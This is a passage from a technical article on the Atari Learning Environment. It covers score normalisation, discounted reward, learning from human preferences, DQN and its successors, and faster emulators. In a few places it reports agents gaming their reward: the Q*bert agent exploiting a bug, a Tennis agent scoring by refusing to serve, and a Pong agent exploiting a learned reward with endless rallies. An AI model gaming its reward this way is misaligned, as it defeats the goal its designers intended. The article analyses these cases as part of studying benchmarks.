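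Bellemare and colleagues also took the range from 37 simple baselines: the random player, 18 agents that each always take a different one of the 18 actions, and 18 more that take their action 95% of the time. A normalized score above 1 means that an agent beat them all, which is a useful check that it learned something. In Freeway, the best learning agent gets only about 0.85. But the scale inflates scores in games where all the baselines do very poorly. In Zaxxon, the baselines range from 0 to 2, so the best learning agent's 3,365 points become about 1,700, enough to dominate an average over all the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the 10.7 points become more than 30, although the agent hardly ever found the first key.

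The remaining option was to normalize scores against the competing algorithms, giving the worst one on each game 0 and the best 1. This keeps every score between 0 and 1 but doesn't show how good the best algorithm is. In Venture, one agent got a 1 for averaging 66 points when the others averaged 0, though none of them played nearly as well as a person. The scores can also change when someone adds an algorithm to the comparison. With only two algorithms, every game gives a 1 and a 0, so Pong scores of −19.0 and −19.2 would become 1 and 0.

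### The human-normalised score

DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN set random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%, which became the standard. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's blog post about the paper, give the formula as:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In Breakout, the DQN paper reports scores of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the tester and 401.2 for DQN. DQN scored 399.5 points more than random play and the tester scored 30.1 more, so DQN's normalized score is 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play and DQN both scored 0 and the tester scored 4,367, so DQN's normalized score is 0%. Collecting the first key, worth 100 points, would have raised it to 2.3%.

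The human reference avoids the worst results of the other scales, because a person scores well above random play in nearly every game, so the denominator is seldom tiny. It also makes the numbers understandable to people outside the field, although their meaning depends on who played and under what conditions.

The percentage still doesn't measure skill evenly across games. DQN's figure of about 1,300% in Breakout overstates how much better it played than the tester. Kumaran and Hassabis describe how it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. Once the ball is there, points come quickly with little effort. In Pong, the tester averaged 9.3 and random play −20.7, so an agent that wins every game 21–0 gets 139%, the highest percentage possible. In Breakout, 139% is about 44 points.

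Normalising scores so that random play is 0% and the human tester is 100% doesn't remove the faults in the underlying score either. In Tennis, the tester averaged −8.9 and random play −23.8. DQN's −2.5 becomes 143%, but an agent that never serves and scores 0 gets 160%. On the same scale, the Q\*bert agent that sometimes found the bug averages about 1,980%.

Bellemare and colleagues considered adding human scores to their reference set but were wary of it, because people often play without trying to get the highest score and bring knowledge that a general learning agent doesn't have. Kumaran and Hassabis similarly point out that someone who sits down to play Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall. The human tester's score is a useful reference point, but the tester and the agent are not equal learners.

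### Training on discounted reward, judging by the total

Researchers judge an agent by the plain sum of its rewards over an episode, but most agents learn to maximise the discounted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t \qquad\qquad \text{training objective} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t$$

Maximizing discounted reward can lead to a lower game score. Suppose an agent can either score once now or move into a position from which it will score five times in 20 seconds. At 15 decisions a second, the five rewards are 300 decisions away. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, each is worth 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so all five together are worth about 0.25, compared with 1 for scoring now. An agent that has learned its objective perfectly takes the single reward and ends the game with a lower score. Skiing is an extreme case because it adds its penalty for missed gates only at the finish.

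With a discount factor of 0.999, which Bellemare and colleagues used, the five later rewards would be worth about 3.7 and the agent would wait for them. According to Machado and colleagues, agents generally reach higher final scores when they train on discounted reward than with γ = 1, even though the final score is not discounted. Without discounting, an agent also has no reason to score now if it could score just as well ten minutes later.

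Castro notes that the best policy depends on the discount factor, so if two agents train with different factors, the theory doesn't determine which of their policies is better. Researchers compare them by undiscounted score as a convention. Castro thinks this may even be desirable, since it tests agents on something different from their training, but wants papers to state the discount factors used for both training and evaluation. This seems reasonable, because most of the agents were not trained to maximize the score that papers report.

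Evolution strategies remove the mismatch between the training reward and the reported score, because they select networks by the score of a whole episode, without discounting or clipping. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also let training episodes continue after a lost life, so an agent could learn to jump off the pyramid in Q\*bert for points. Training on the reported score makes it a fairer test of the algorithm, but also makes the agent better at finding flaws in the score.

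### Learning Atari games without seeing the score

The score can measure an agent's progress even when it isn't the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games without giving them the score as reward, then used the score to measure how well the agents had done.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the researchers hid the score from the agent by painting a black box over the part of the screen that displays it. They also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, a car-racing game. They withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of the game, because an agent can infer from these that something has gone wrong.

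The agents learned instead from people, mostly contractors with no special expertise, who watched pairs of 1.7-second clips and chose the one in which better things happened. They could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. Each answer took three to five seconds. Before starting, the contractors had to play the game for five minutes, and they had a line or two of advice on what counts as good play. For Space Invaders, the advice was to shoot enemy ships and avoid getting shot.

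A second neural network, the reward predictor, turned these choices into a reward. It assigns a number to what is on the screen at each moment, and the sum over a clip determines how likely a person is to prefer it:

$$\hat{P}\left[\text{clip 1 preferred}\right] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the predicted totals for the two clips. The probability is 50% if they are equal, 73% if the first is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a few careless answers could not distort the predictor too much.

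The agent then played and learned from the predicted reward while the software picked new pairs of clips from its play and the predictor learned from people's new answers. To save human effort, the software trained three predictors and asked people about the pairs on which their predictions differed most. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, so they saw about 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or roughly 0.5%. The comparisons took about five hours, which Christiano and colleagues priced at $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

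The researchers compared agents trained on people's comparisons of clips with agents trained on the real score. To see how much of any gap was due to human error, they also trained agents on artificial comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with more points. These agents matched or came close to the score-trained agents on Beam Rider and Pong, and got near them more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never caught up. Real people's comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number of artificial ones, or slightly worse.

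Feedback from people worked much worse on Q\*bert, where the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing and hard to judge. People were also told to consider only what happened in the clip, and 1.7 seconds of play may not show whether a move was good.

In Enduro, the agent trained on people's choices between clips beat the one trained on the score. Players earn points by passing other cars, and an agent that drives at random seldom passes any, so it learns little from the score. The people comparing clips tended to prefer any in which the car was making progress towards passing another, so their choices rewarded early progress that the score does not. The agent trained on these choices did about as well as DQN. This result, like all those with real people, comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three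 runs.

The agent in this experiment still received knowledge about each game, but it came from contractors who had read a description of good play, not from the score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn these games without such knowledge. In some respects the contractors supplied more than the score does. A player who is shot in Space Invaders loses a life but no points, and the contractors had instructions to treat being shot as very bad.

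An agent can also exploit a learned reward. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and trained the predictor on those alone. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The predictor was trained only on clips of bad play, where one clip was better than another mostly because the player missed the ball less. Collecting comparisons throughout training mostly prevented this, because people could then judge the strange behaviour.

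Human comparisons can also set goals that the score doesn't include. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons of their own to train an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them. The agent drove almost exactly alongside other cars for a large part of each episode, though changes in the background confused it. Enduro's score doesn't measure success at this task, so they had to judge the agent by watching it drive.

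The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes how Ibarz and colleagues extended the method in 2018 by adding recordings of human play. The agent first learned from the recordings, and the reward predictor then treated every human clip as better than every agent clip. This assumption is reasonable in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where people reach rewards that agents never find, but it becomes false once the agent plays better than the person in the recording.

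## The first results and DQN: one algorithm for many games

Bellemare and colleagues published the ALE with scores from their own agents, to give later researchers a baseline. Some of these agents learned by playing, and others used the emulator to search ahead. In December 2013, six months after the journal version of their paper, DeepMind presented DQN, which learned from the screen and outscored the earlier learning agents on all seven games in its test. Later agents long ago passed all of these scores, but much of how researchers use the benchmark began with these early results.

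### Learning from hand-made features

The learning agents in the ALE paper estimated an *action value*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). This is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate action values can play well by always picking the action with the highest value.

Atari games have far too many situations to estimate each one separately, so Bellemare and colleagues described each situation by a list of yes-or-no features, such as "there is red in this part of the screen". The agent keeps one weight per feature for every action, and it estimates an action's *Q* by adding up that action's weights for the features that are present. After each step, the SARSA algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the old estimate closer to the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation and action. The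 agent takes a random action 5% of the time to keep learning what other actions do.

An agent like this can only learn what its features let it express. If no feature relates the ball's position to the paddle's, no set of weights will play Breakout well. Bellemare and colleagues tried five sets of features:

- Basic divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and records which of the 128 colours appear in each tile, which makes 28,672 features.
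- BASS does the same with only eight colours, but adds a feature for every pair, such as "green in this tile and red in that one".
- DISCO looks for moving objects, sorts them into classes such as cars and chickens, and records their positions and speeds.
- LSH compresses the whole screen with random projections, chosen so that similar screens tend to share features.
- RAM ignores the screen and uses the 1,024 bits of the console's memory, plus every pair of bits.

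Bellemare and colleagues tuned their agents on five games and then ran them on 50 others. On each game, an agent played 5,000 training episodes of at most five minutes each, then 500 test episodes with learning turned off. They repeated this 30 times per game and reported the average.

In 40 of the 55 games, a learning agent scored higher than all the trivial baselines, such as random play or repeating a single action. BASS had the best score most often. DISCO did reasonably well on the games used for tuning but badly on the new ones, where its object detection was less reliable. BASS beat it significantly in 48 games and lost to it in five. Surprisingly, the RAM agent had no advantage over agents that used the screen, even though the console's memory holds the full state of the game. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that the screen image has structure that is hard to extract from the bits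 in memory.

Beating the baselines did not take much skill. The best learning agent still lost almost every point in Pong. It outscored a human beginner in all five games for which the paper reports a beginner's score, but the beginner had never used an Atari 2600. In Seaquest, the beginner averaged 156 points and the agent 665, while the expert DeepMind used for comparison later that year scored 28,010.

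### Searching with the emulator as a perfect model

An agent that can save and restore the game doesn't need to learn what its actions do, because it can try them and see. But it can't try every sequence of actions. With 18 possible actions at each of the 60 frames in a second, one second of play has 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, possible sequences, far more than any computer could simulate. Bellemare and colleagues chose an action only every fifth frame, which reduces a second to 12 decisions and about 10¹⁵ sequences, still too many to simulate.

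Their simpler search method, breadth-first search, tries every sequence of one decision, then every sequence of two, and so on until it uses up its budget. About 100,000 simulated steps are enough for four decisions, or a third of a second of play. In many games this lets the agent pick up nearby points and avoid immediate death, but little else. In Seaquest, the submarine must collect a diver and return to the surface before its air runs out. Breadth-first search scored 288 in that game, less than an agent that takes the same action 95% of the time.

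The other method, UCT, is a form of the Monte Carlo tree search used in General Game Playing. It runs 500 simulations before each decision and looks up to 300 frames (five seconds) ahead. Each simulation favors branches that have led to high rewards so far, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. It then continues with random moves, adds up the reward, and updates the estimates for the branches it passed through. UCT scored 5,132 in Seaquest and won every point in Pong.

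Together, the two search methods beat both the learning agents and the baselines in 49 of 55 games. Four of the six exceptions were Freeway, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where rewards are rare and an agent has to plan a long way ahead. In Freeway, UCT averaged 0.4 crossings, while an agent that mostly pushes up averaged 22.5. Random moves rarely get the chicken across the road within five seconds, so most simulations probably ended with no reward, leaving the search no basis for choosing a move.

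UCT search took about 15 seconds per decision. A five-minute episode contains 3,600 decisions, so one game could take 15 hours. The agent also learns nothing from the search, and the next game takes just as long. Still, the search results showed that an agent choosing 12 actions a second could score far higher than the learning agents had. In Space Invaders, for example, UCT averaged 2,718 and the best learning agent averaged 250.

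### How DQN works

Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that before 2013 games researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate, and that many students' theses had confirmed this. The famous exception was TD-Gammon, which had taught itself to play backgammon at a superhuman level some 20 years earlier. Similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many people concluded that the method only suited backgammon. Theorists had also shown that combining a neural network with Q-learning, the algorithm DQN builds on, could make the estimates diverge instead of settling down. Most researchers therefore kept to linear methods like those in the ALE paper.

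In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the hand-made features with features learned by a network. DQN's input is the stack of four processed pictures, each 84 by 84 pixels. The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the picture, so a filter that has learned to detect an alien detects it in any position. The 2013 version has 16 filters in its first layer and 32 in its second, followed by a layer of 256 units that combines their outputs, with about 680,000 adjustable weights in all. The 2015 version has three layers of filters.

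The network outputs an estimate of *Q* for each action the game uses, so DQN can compare all the actions in a single run. Some earlier designs took the action as part of the input and had to run the network once for every action.

DQN takes either the action with the highest value or a random one. At the start of training every action is random. The share of random actions falls steadily to 10% over the first million frames and then stays there.

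The network learns by comparing its estimate with a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^{-})$$

Here *r* is the reward that followed the action, *s′* is the next situation, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is the value of the best action available in *s′*. If the episode ended, the target is *r*. SARSA uses the action that the agent took next, whereas Q-learning uses the best one. An agent can therefore use Q-learning to learn from old experience, collected when it was playing differently.

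DQN learns from a replay memory that holds its most recent million steps. Each record contains the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. After each new step, DQN draws 32 records at random and learns from those. Successive screens are almost identical, so an agent that learned only from its latest steps would get a very lopsided sample. Mnih and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If the network estimates that moving left is best, the agent spends its time on the left, and all its new data comes from there. Drawing at random from a long history reduces both problems and lets the agent use each step many times. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, switching off the replay memory made DQN's performance much worse.

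The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the *target network*, a frozen copy of the main network that DQN replaces with a newer copy from time to time. The 2013 algorithm had no such copy and computed the target with the weights it was adjusting. Because the next situation usually looks almost the same as the current one, raising the estimate for the current one also tended to raise the target. The frozen copy keeps the target fixed between replacements.

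Each update then changes the main network's weights θ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^{-}) - Q(s, a; \theta) \right] \nabla_{\theta}\, Q(s, a; \theta)$$

The part in square brackets is the error, α is the learning rate, and the last term measures how much each weight affects the estimate.

Suppose an agent in Space Invaders moves left just as an earlier shot hits a 30-point alien. DQN records the reward as 1. The network had estimated the value of moving left at 2.0, and the frozen copy puts the best action in the next situation at 1.8. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.8 = 2.782, so the error is 0.782. Take a weight that moves the estimate by half as much as the weight itself changes, and a learning rate of 0.01. The update raises that weight by 0.01 × 0.782 × 0.5, or about 0.004. The same happens to every other weight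 in proportion to its effect, and DQN averages the changes over the 32 records. (Mnih and colleagues used a refinement called RMSProp, which also rescales the step for each weight.)

### What reward clipping does

The alien was worth 30 points but counted as 1 because DQN clips its rewards, keeping only the sign of each. With 30 points, the error in the example would have been 29.782 and the change in the weight 38 times as large. In a game that awards thousands of points at a time, the same learning rate would have made the network's estimates swing wildly.

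Because DQN trains on clipped rewards, it learns to maximise how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. If a Space Invaders agent ignores the mother ship, an observer can't tell whether the agent failed to learn how to hit it or had no incentive to try.

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards only during training and reported scores in the games' own points. They acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, but their paper includes no run without it.

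### Seven games, then 49

The 2013 study used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings for all seven games, except that the agent saw every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth. Mnih and colleagues made this change because the aliens' lasers blink at a rate that makes them invisible to an agent that sees every fourth frame. DQN trains a new network from scratch for each game, so nothing it learns in Pong carries over to Breakout.

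The study trained DQN for 10 million frames per game. DeepMind's 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the test to 49 games and 200 million frames each. The table shows both sets of scores for the original seven games, along with the scores of the best earlier learning agent and the human player from each study.

| Game | Best earlier learner | DQN, 2013 | Human, 2013 | DQN, 2015 | Human, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
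| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 6,846 | 5,775 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 | 401 | 32 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 | 302 | 310 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 | 19 | 9 |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10,596 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 5,286 | 20,182 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 1,976 | 1,652 |

In 2013 DQN beat the human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong and came fairly close at Beam Rider. Mnih and colleagues thought the other three games were harder because they require long-term strategy. An evolutionary method from Hausknecht's group scored 1,720 points in its best episode of Space Invaders, compared with 1,075 in DQN's best. That version of the method used a hand-built object detector and found fixed sequences of moves, which Mnih and colleagues doubted would still work if the game changed slightly.

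DQN's value estimates also changed sensibly during play. In one Seaquest clip, the predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy was gone. The estimates didn't diverge in any of the seven games, though Mnih and colleagues had no theoretical guarantee that they wouldn't.

In 2015, DQN was tested on 49 games and beat the best previous learning methods in 43, according to Kumaran and Hassabis. The headline result was that DQN reached the level of a professional games tester in 29 games. DeepMind set that level at 75% of the tester's human-normalised score. Later accounts often leave out this threshold. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that DQN exceeded human-level performance in 29 games, but DQN outscored the tester in only 23. In the other six, including Enduro and Q\*bert,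 its human-normalised score was between 75% and 100%.

The result also depends on which human DQN is compared with. In Space Invaders, its 1,976 points beat the 2015 tester's score but were little more than half of the 2013 expert's.

DQN's scores varied widely between games. It reached about 2,540% of the tester's level in Video Pinball and 1,710% in Boxing, both higher than in Breakout. The Video Pinball figure is so high partly because the tester scored only 1,041 points more than random play. Montezuma's Revenge was the only game in which DQN scored exactly zero. It stayed close to random play in Private Eye, at about 3% of the tester's level, Gravitar (5%), Frostbite (6%) and Asteroids (7%).

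*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) trained agents on DQN's two worst games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, from starting points taken from human play. The agents improved substantially on earlier learning methods, using the same kind of network as DQN and taking only the pixels as input. This suggests that DQN's main problem in these games was reaching rewards to learn from, more than interpreting the screen.

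### How close simple features came

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, questioned how much of DQN's success came from what it learned rather than from useful assumptions its designers had built into the network. The network uses the same filters all over the screen, takes in several frames at once, and has filters about the right size for the small objects in Atari games. Liang and colleagues added similar assumptions to the ALE paper's Basic features one at a time and kept the old SARSA algorithm.

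They began with features such as "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel", regardless of where on the screen the two are. This change alone raised the average Pong score from −19.2 to 4.9. Next they added pairs that compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier, to capture movement. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs, which roughly correspond to objects, and used the positions of the blobs. This nearly doubled the score in Q\*bert, from 3,609 to 6,947. The final set, which they called Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, most of which never occur.

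They trained Blob-PROST for 200 million frames, like DQN, but ran it 24 times on each game where DeepMind had run DQN once. This makes a clean comparison impossible, so they tried several:

| | Blob-PROST, middle run | Blob-PROST, best run | DQN, single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a higher score than DQN | 21 of 49 | 32 of 49 | |
| Games at 75% of the tester's level or above | 20 of 49 | 34 of 49 | 29 of 49 |

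Using the best of 24 runs overstates Blob-PROST's performance, but using the middle run is slightly unfair to it because DQN's score was also selected. DeepMind tested DQN every 4 million frames during training and reported the best version's score, while Liang and colleagues tested Blob-PROST only at the end. This can matter a lot, as it did in Up 'n Down, where many Blob-PROST runs improved steadily and then collapsed. The average score there was about 12,200, and the best run scored about 41,300. If DQN had similar collapses, its published scores would not show them.

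Liang and colleagues concluded that Blob-PROST was competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall, which seems fair. The two methods were good at different games. Blob-PROST averaged 3,390 in Frostbite against DQN's 328, and 778 in Montezuma's Revenge against 0. DQN scored 57,997 in Star Gunner against Blob-PROST's 1,228, and about nine times Blob-PROST's score in Breakout. At least one of Blob-PROST's wins means little, because it averaged 0.0 in Tennis against DQN's −2.5, and an agent can get 0 in Tennis by refusing to serve.

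Blob-PROST also needed much less computation. On the same ordinary processor, it handled 280 to 1,500 frames a second, while DQN handled about 20. At that speed, DQN would take almost four months to process 200 million frames. A graphics processor cut this to about a week, which was still too long for most groups to repeat 24 times on 49 games.

These results weaken the claim that DQN did well because it discovered special features for each game. They are weaker evidence against learned features in general, because people designed Blob-PROST after seeing DQN work, and its blobs rely on Atari objects having flat, distinct colours. A network can also adapt to inputs for which nobody has designed good features. In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016), networks trained with deep Q-learning on the console's memory instead of the screen got results comparable to a convolutional network's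 in Bowling, Breakout and Seaquest. In the ALE paper, the linear agent reading the same memory beat a random player in Breakout by only 2.5 points.

### What changed after DQN

Before DQN, most research on the ALE tried to find better features for linear methods. Most later research used deep networks, a shift that Chrabaszcz and colleagues credit to the *Nature* paper. Machado and colleagues write that the number of papers using the ALE grew rapidly, reaching hundreds by 2017. Researchers organised the first workshop on learning general competence in video games in 2015.

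DQN's choices became the defaults, including the four stacked frames, the clipped rewards and the budget of 200 million frames. The ALE paper had instead limited training to 5,000 episodes, which gave fast learners more practice because in many games an agent that plays better survives longer. Counting frames fixed this problem, but it also made DeepMind's comparisons look less even. At five minutes each, 5,000 episodes come to at most 90 million frames, and Liang and colleagues objected that DQN's published rivals had trained on far less data. The objection probably applies less to the 2013 study, where DQN had only 10 million frames.

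Rerunning someone else's algorithm on dozens of games took a lot of computing time, so many researchers compared their agents against scores copied from earlier papers, even when those papers had used different rules for ending an episode or counting frames. Machado and colleagues found that researchers often ignored these differences, which made some of the comparisons misleading.

DeepMind later combined deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that had outscored the learning agents in the ALE paper. The resulting program, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat writes that experts had expected programs to take at least another ten years to reach that level.

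## Running games faster than real time and in parallel

The Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so DQN's training budget of 200 million frames is 38.6 days of continuous play. (Castro gives this as "around 38 hours", which should read days.) An emulator can run much faster because the console's processor ran at only 1.19 MHz. Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2013 that the ALE could emulate up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times real time. At that speed, 200 million frames take just over nine hours.

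*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists DQN's training time as 9.5 days per game on one graphics processor, or about 240 frames a second. Emulating the game at full speed would take only 4% of that time.

### Where the rest of the time goes

DQN spends most of its time on its neural network. It runs the network once for each of the 50 million decisions. In each learning step, it runs the main network on 32 stored records and the target network on the 32 situations that followed, then works backwards through the main network to calculate how to change each weight.

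Other algorithms divide the time differently. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used later method, plays several copies of a game at once and updates its network much less often per frame. In *EnvPool*, Weng, Lin and colleagues (2022) timed a standard PPO program on Breakout with eight copies of the game. The run took 200 minutes when the program advanced the games one after another, and about 73 minutes after they replaced only the part that runs the games and prepares the pictures. The original part must therefore have taken at least 127 of the 200 minutes.

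The emulator usually runs on the CPU and the network on a graphics processor (GPU). At every step, the CPU sends images to the GPU and the GPU sends actions back, so each spends time waiting for the other. Running more copies of the game gives the GPU more to process at once, but it also changes the data the agent learns from.

### A3C: many learners, no replay memory

DQN needs its replay memory to avoid learning only from its latest steps, which are similar to one another. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the memory with many players running at once. At any moment one player may be starting a game of Space Invaders while another is down to its last life, so their combined experience is already varied.

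An earlier DeepMind system, Gorila, had spread DQN over 130 machines. It had 100 processes, each with its own player, replay memory and learner, and 30 servers that held the shared network. On many games it reached DQN's score more than 20 times faster. Mnih and colleagues used a single machine with 16 processor cores and no GPU. Their best method, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), trains one network that gives a probability for each action (the actor) and an estimate of the situation's value (the critic). Each thread has its own copy of the game and repeats the following steps:

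1. It copies the current weights of the shared network.
2. It plays a few steps, five for example, choosing actions with the probabilities that the network gives.
3. It calculates how much better or worse things went after each action than the critic had expected.
4. It works out how to change the weights, applies the change to the shared network without waiting for the other threads, and starts again.

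The quantity in step 3 is the *advantage*:

$$A = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{k}\, V(s_k) - V(s_0)$$

Here *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the rewards for the next *k* actions, and *V* is the critic's estimate for the situation before (*s*₀) and after (*s*ₖ) those actions.

Suppose the critic values a situation at 2.0. The third action brings a reward of 1, and after five actions the critic values the new situation at 1.8. With γ at 0.99, the advantage is 0.98 + 1.71 − 2.0, or 0.69. Because this is positive, the update makes the first action more likely and raises the critic's estimate of the first situation. A small bonus for spreading out the action probabilities helps keep the network from settling on one action too early.

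Dropping the replay memory also widens the choice of algorithms, because replay only suits methods that can learn from old experience, such as Q-learning. With parallel players, Mnih and colleagues could also train deep networks with SARSA and actor-critic methods. They found that giving each thread a different rate of random actions made learning more robust.

A3C trained for four days per game, and training time fell roughly in proportion to the number of threads. The comparison of learning speed on five games is biased towards the new methods, because Mnih and colleagues ran each one 50 times with different learning rates and averaged the best five runs. DQN's curve averages five runs with fixed settings.

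In A3C, a thread may calculate its update from weights that other threads have since replaced. *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this problem and presents a parallel actor-critic that reached the best Atari results of its time after a few hours of training. A2C, the synchronous version of A3C, avoids the problem by making all players wait for one another, so one network can choose all their actions in a single batch and then update once.

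### Ape-X: many players and one learner

Horgan and colleagues kept the replay memory and separated playing from learning. Their system, Ape-X, had 360 players, each on its own processor core, and one learner on a GPU.

Each player runs its own copy of the game and the network. It stores its experience locally and sends it to a shared memory in batches of 50 steps. It gives each step a priority based on how far the network's estimate was from the target. The learner draws 512 steps at a time, favouring those with high priority, and makes about 19 updates a second. It then recalculates the priorities of the steps it used. Every 400 frames, or about 2.8 seconds, each player fetches the latest weights from the learner.

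The players differ in how often they act at random. The rate for player *i* of *N*, counting from 0, is:

$$\epsilon_i = 0.4^{\,1 + 7i/(N-1)}$$

The player that explores most takes a random action 40% of the time, and the one that explores least does so about once in 1,500 decisions. Players that explore less get further into a game, while the others try actions that the current policy wouldn't choose. Horgan and colleagues had the players share experience rather than changes to the weights because experience goes out of date more slowly. The players and the learner could run in different data centres.

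Each player ran at only about 139 frames a second, little more than twice the speed of the console, probably because it had to run the network on a single core. Together they produced about 50,000 frames a second, or 12,500 steps. The learner processed about 9,700 steps a second, so on average it used each step less than once, whereas the 2013 version of DQN drew 32 old steps for every new one.

The table shows results that Horgan and colleagues collected, given as median human-normalised scores over 57 games. Test games started from positions taken from human play. Rainbow, an improved DQN, was the strongest single-machine agent that used the same settings for every game. An agent called UNREAL reached 250% on 16 cores, but its designers had tuned its settings for each game separately.

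| Agent | Frames per game | Training time | Hardware per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 9.5 days | 1 GPU | 68% |
| Gorila (49 games) | not given | about 4 days | 130 machines | 78% |
| A3C | not given | 4 days | 16 cores | 117% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 10 days | 1 GPU | 153% |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 376 cores, 1 GPU | 358% |

Ape-X took half as long as Rainbow but used 114 times as many frames, so the table doesn't show that it learns better from a given amount of play. In a separate test on six games, scores kept improving as the number of players rose from 8 to 256. The learner made the same number of updates each time, so the gain must have come from fresher or more varied experience.

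### Faster emulators

Most research groups cannot afford to rent 360 cores per game, so several projects have tried to get similar speeds from one machine. Dalton, Frosio and Garland (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation*, moved the emulator onto the GPU, so game images no longer have to be copied between the CPU and GPU. Their program, CuLE, runs thousands of copies of a game at once.

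A GPU is fastest when neighbouring threads execute the same instruction. Copies of a game that start in the same state do this at first, but begin to execute different instructions as their players choose different actions, which reduced CuLE's speed by up to 30%. Restarting a game takes up to 94 frames and would make the problem worse, so CuLE prepares 30 starting positions in advance and copies one when a game ends. It also runs the game's code separately from the drawing, and doesn't draw frames the agent will never see.

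With 4,096 copies of a game running in parallel, CuLE ran Up 'n Down at 41,000 frames a second and River Raid at 155,000, with a median of 64,000 over all games. The usual CPU emulator levelled off at about 18,000. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 155 million frames an hour, but 155,000 a second would be 558 million an hour.) At CuLE's median speed, each copy ran at only about 16 frames a second, roughly a quarter of the console's pace.

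Faster emulation alone did not speed up learning. In a test on Pong, A2C took 21 minutes to reach a score of 18 with 120 games running on the CPU. With 1,200 games on the GPU, it produced about two and a half times as many frames a second but did not reach that score, because the network updated only 1.8 times a second instead of 7.2. Dalton and colleagues then had the network learn more often, from smaller groups of games and over longer stretches of play. With this change, the GPU version reached 18 in 3.1 minutes. The CPU version also improved, to 8.4 minutes, and much of the gain therefore came from the learning schedule.

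Weng and colleagues' EnvPool runs the games on the CPU in C++, which avoids the overhead of Python, the language in which most researchers write their agents. If 100 games are running, it can send the agent the results of the first 90 to finish a step without waiting for the rest. On a laptop with 12 cores it reached 49,000 frames a second, compared with 16,000 for the usual Python method. On a machine with 256 cores it reached 1.07 million, compared with 72,000.

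The EnvPool paper also reported training an agent to play Pong well on a laptop in about five minutes, while an older PPO program took 100 minutes. Part of the speedup came from new settings, with 64 copies of the game instead of 8, and these runs needed more frames to reach the same score. With unchanged settings, agents trained using EnvPool learned as much per frame as those trained using the slower software.

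EnvPool still has to move data from the CPU to the GPU. *Octax* (2025), a collection of arcade games for GPUs, identifies this transfer as the remaining limit of such systems. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *JAXtari* by rewriting the games from scratch in JAX, a Python library whose programs run on GPUs. They wanted to compare their version with CuLE but couldn't get CuLE to run because it depends on software that is years out of date.

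The next table gives the speed of the games alone, without a learning agent. JAXtari reports speed in steps of four frames, which the table converts to frames. ALE-VectorEnv, a recent addition to the ALE, is based on EnvPool's approach.

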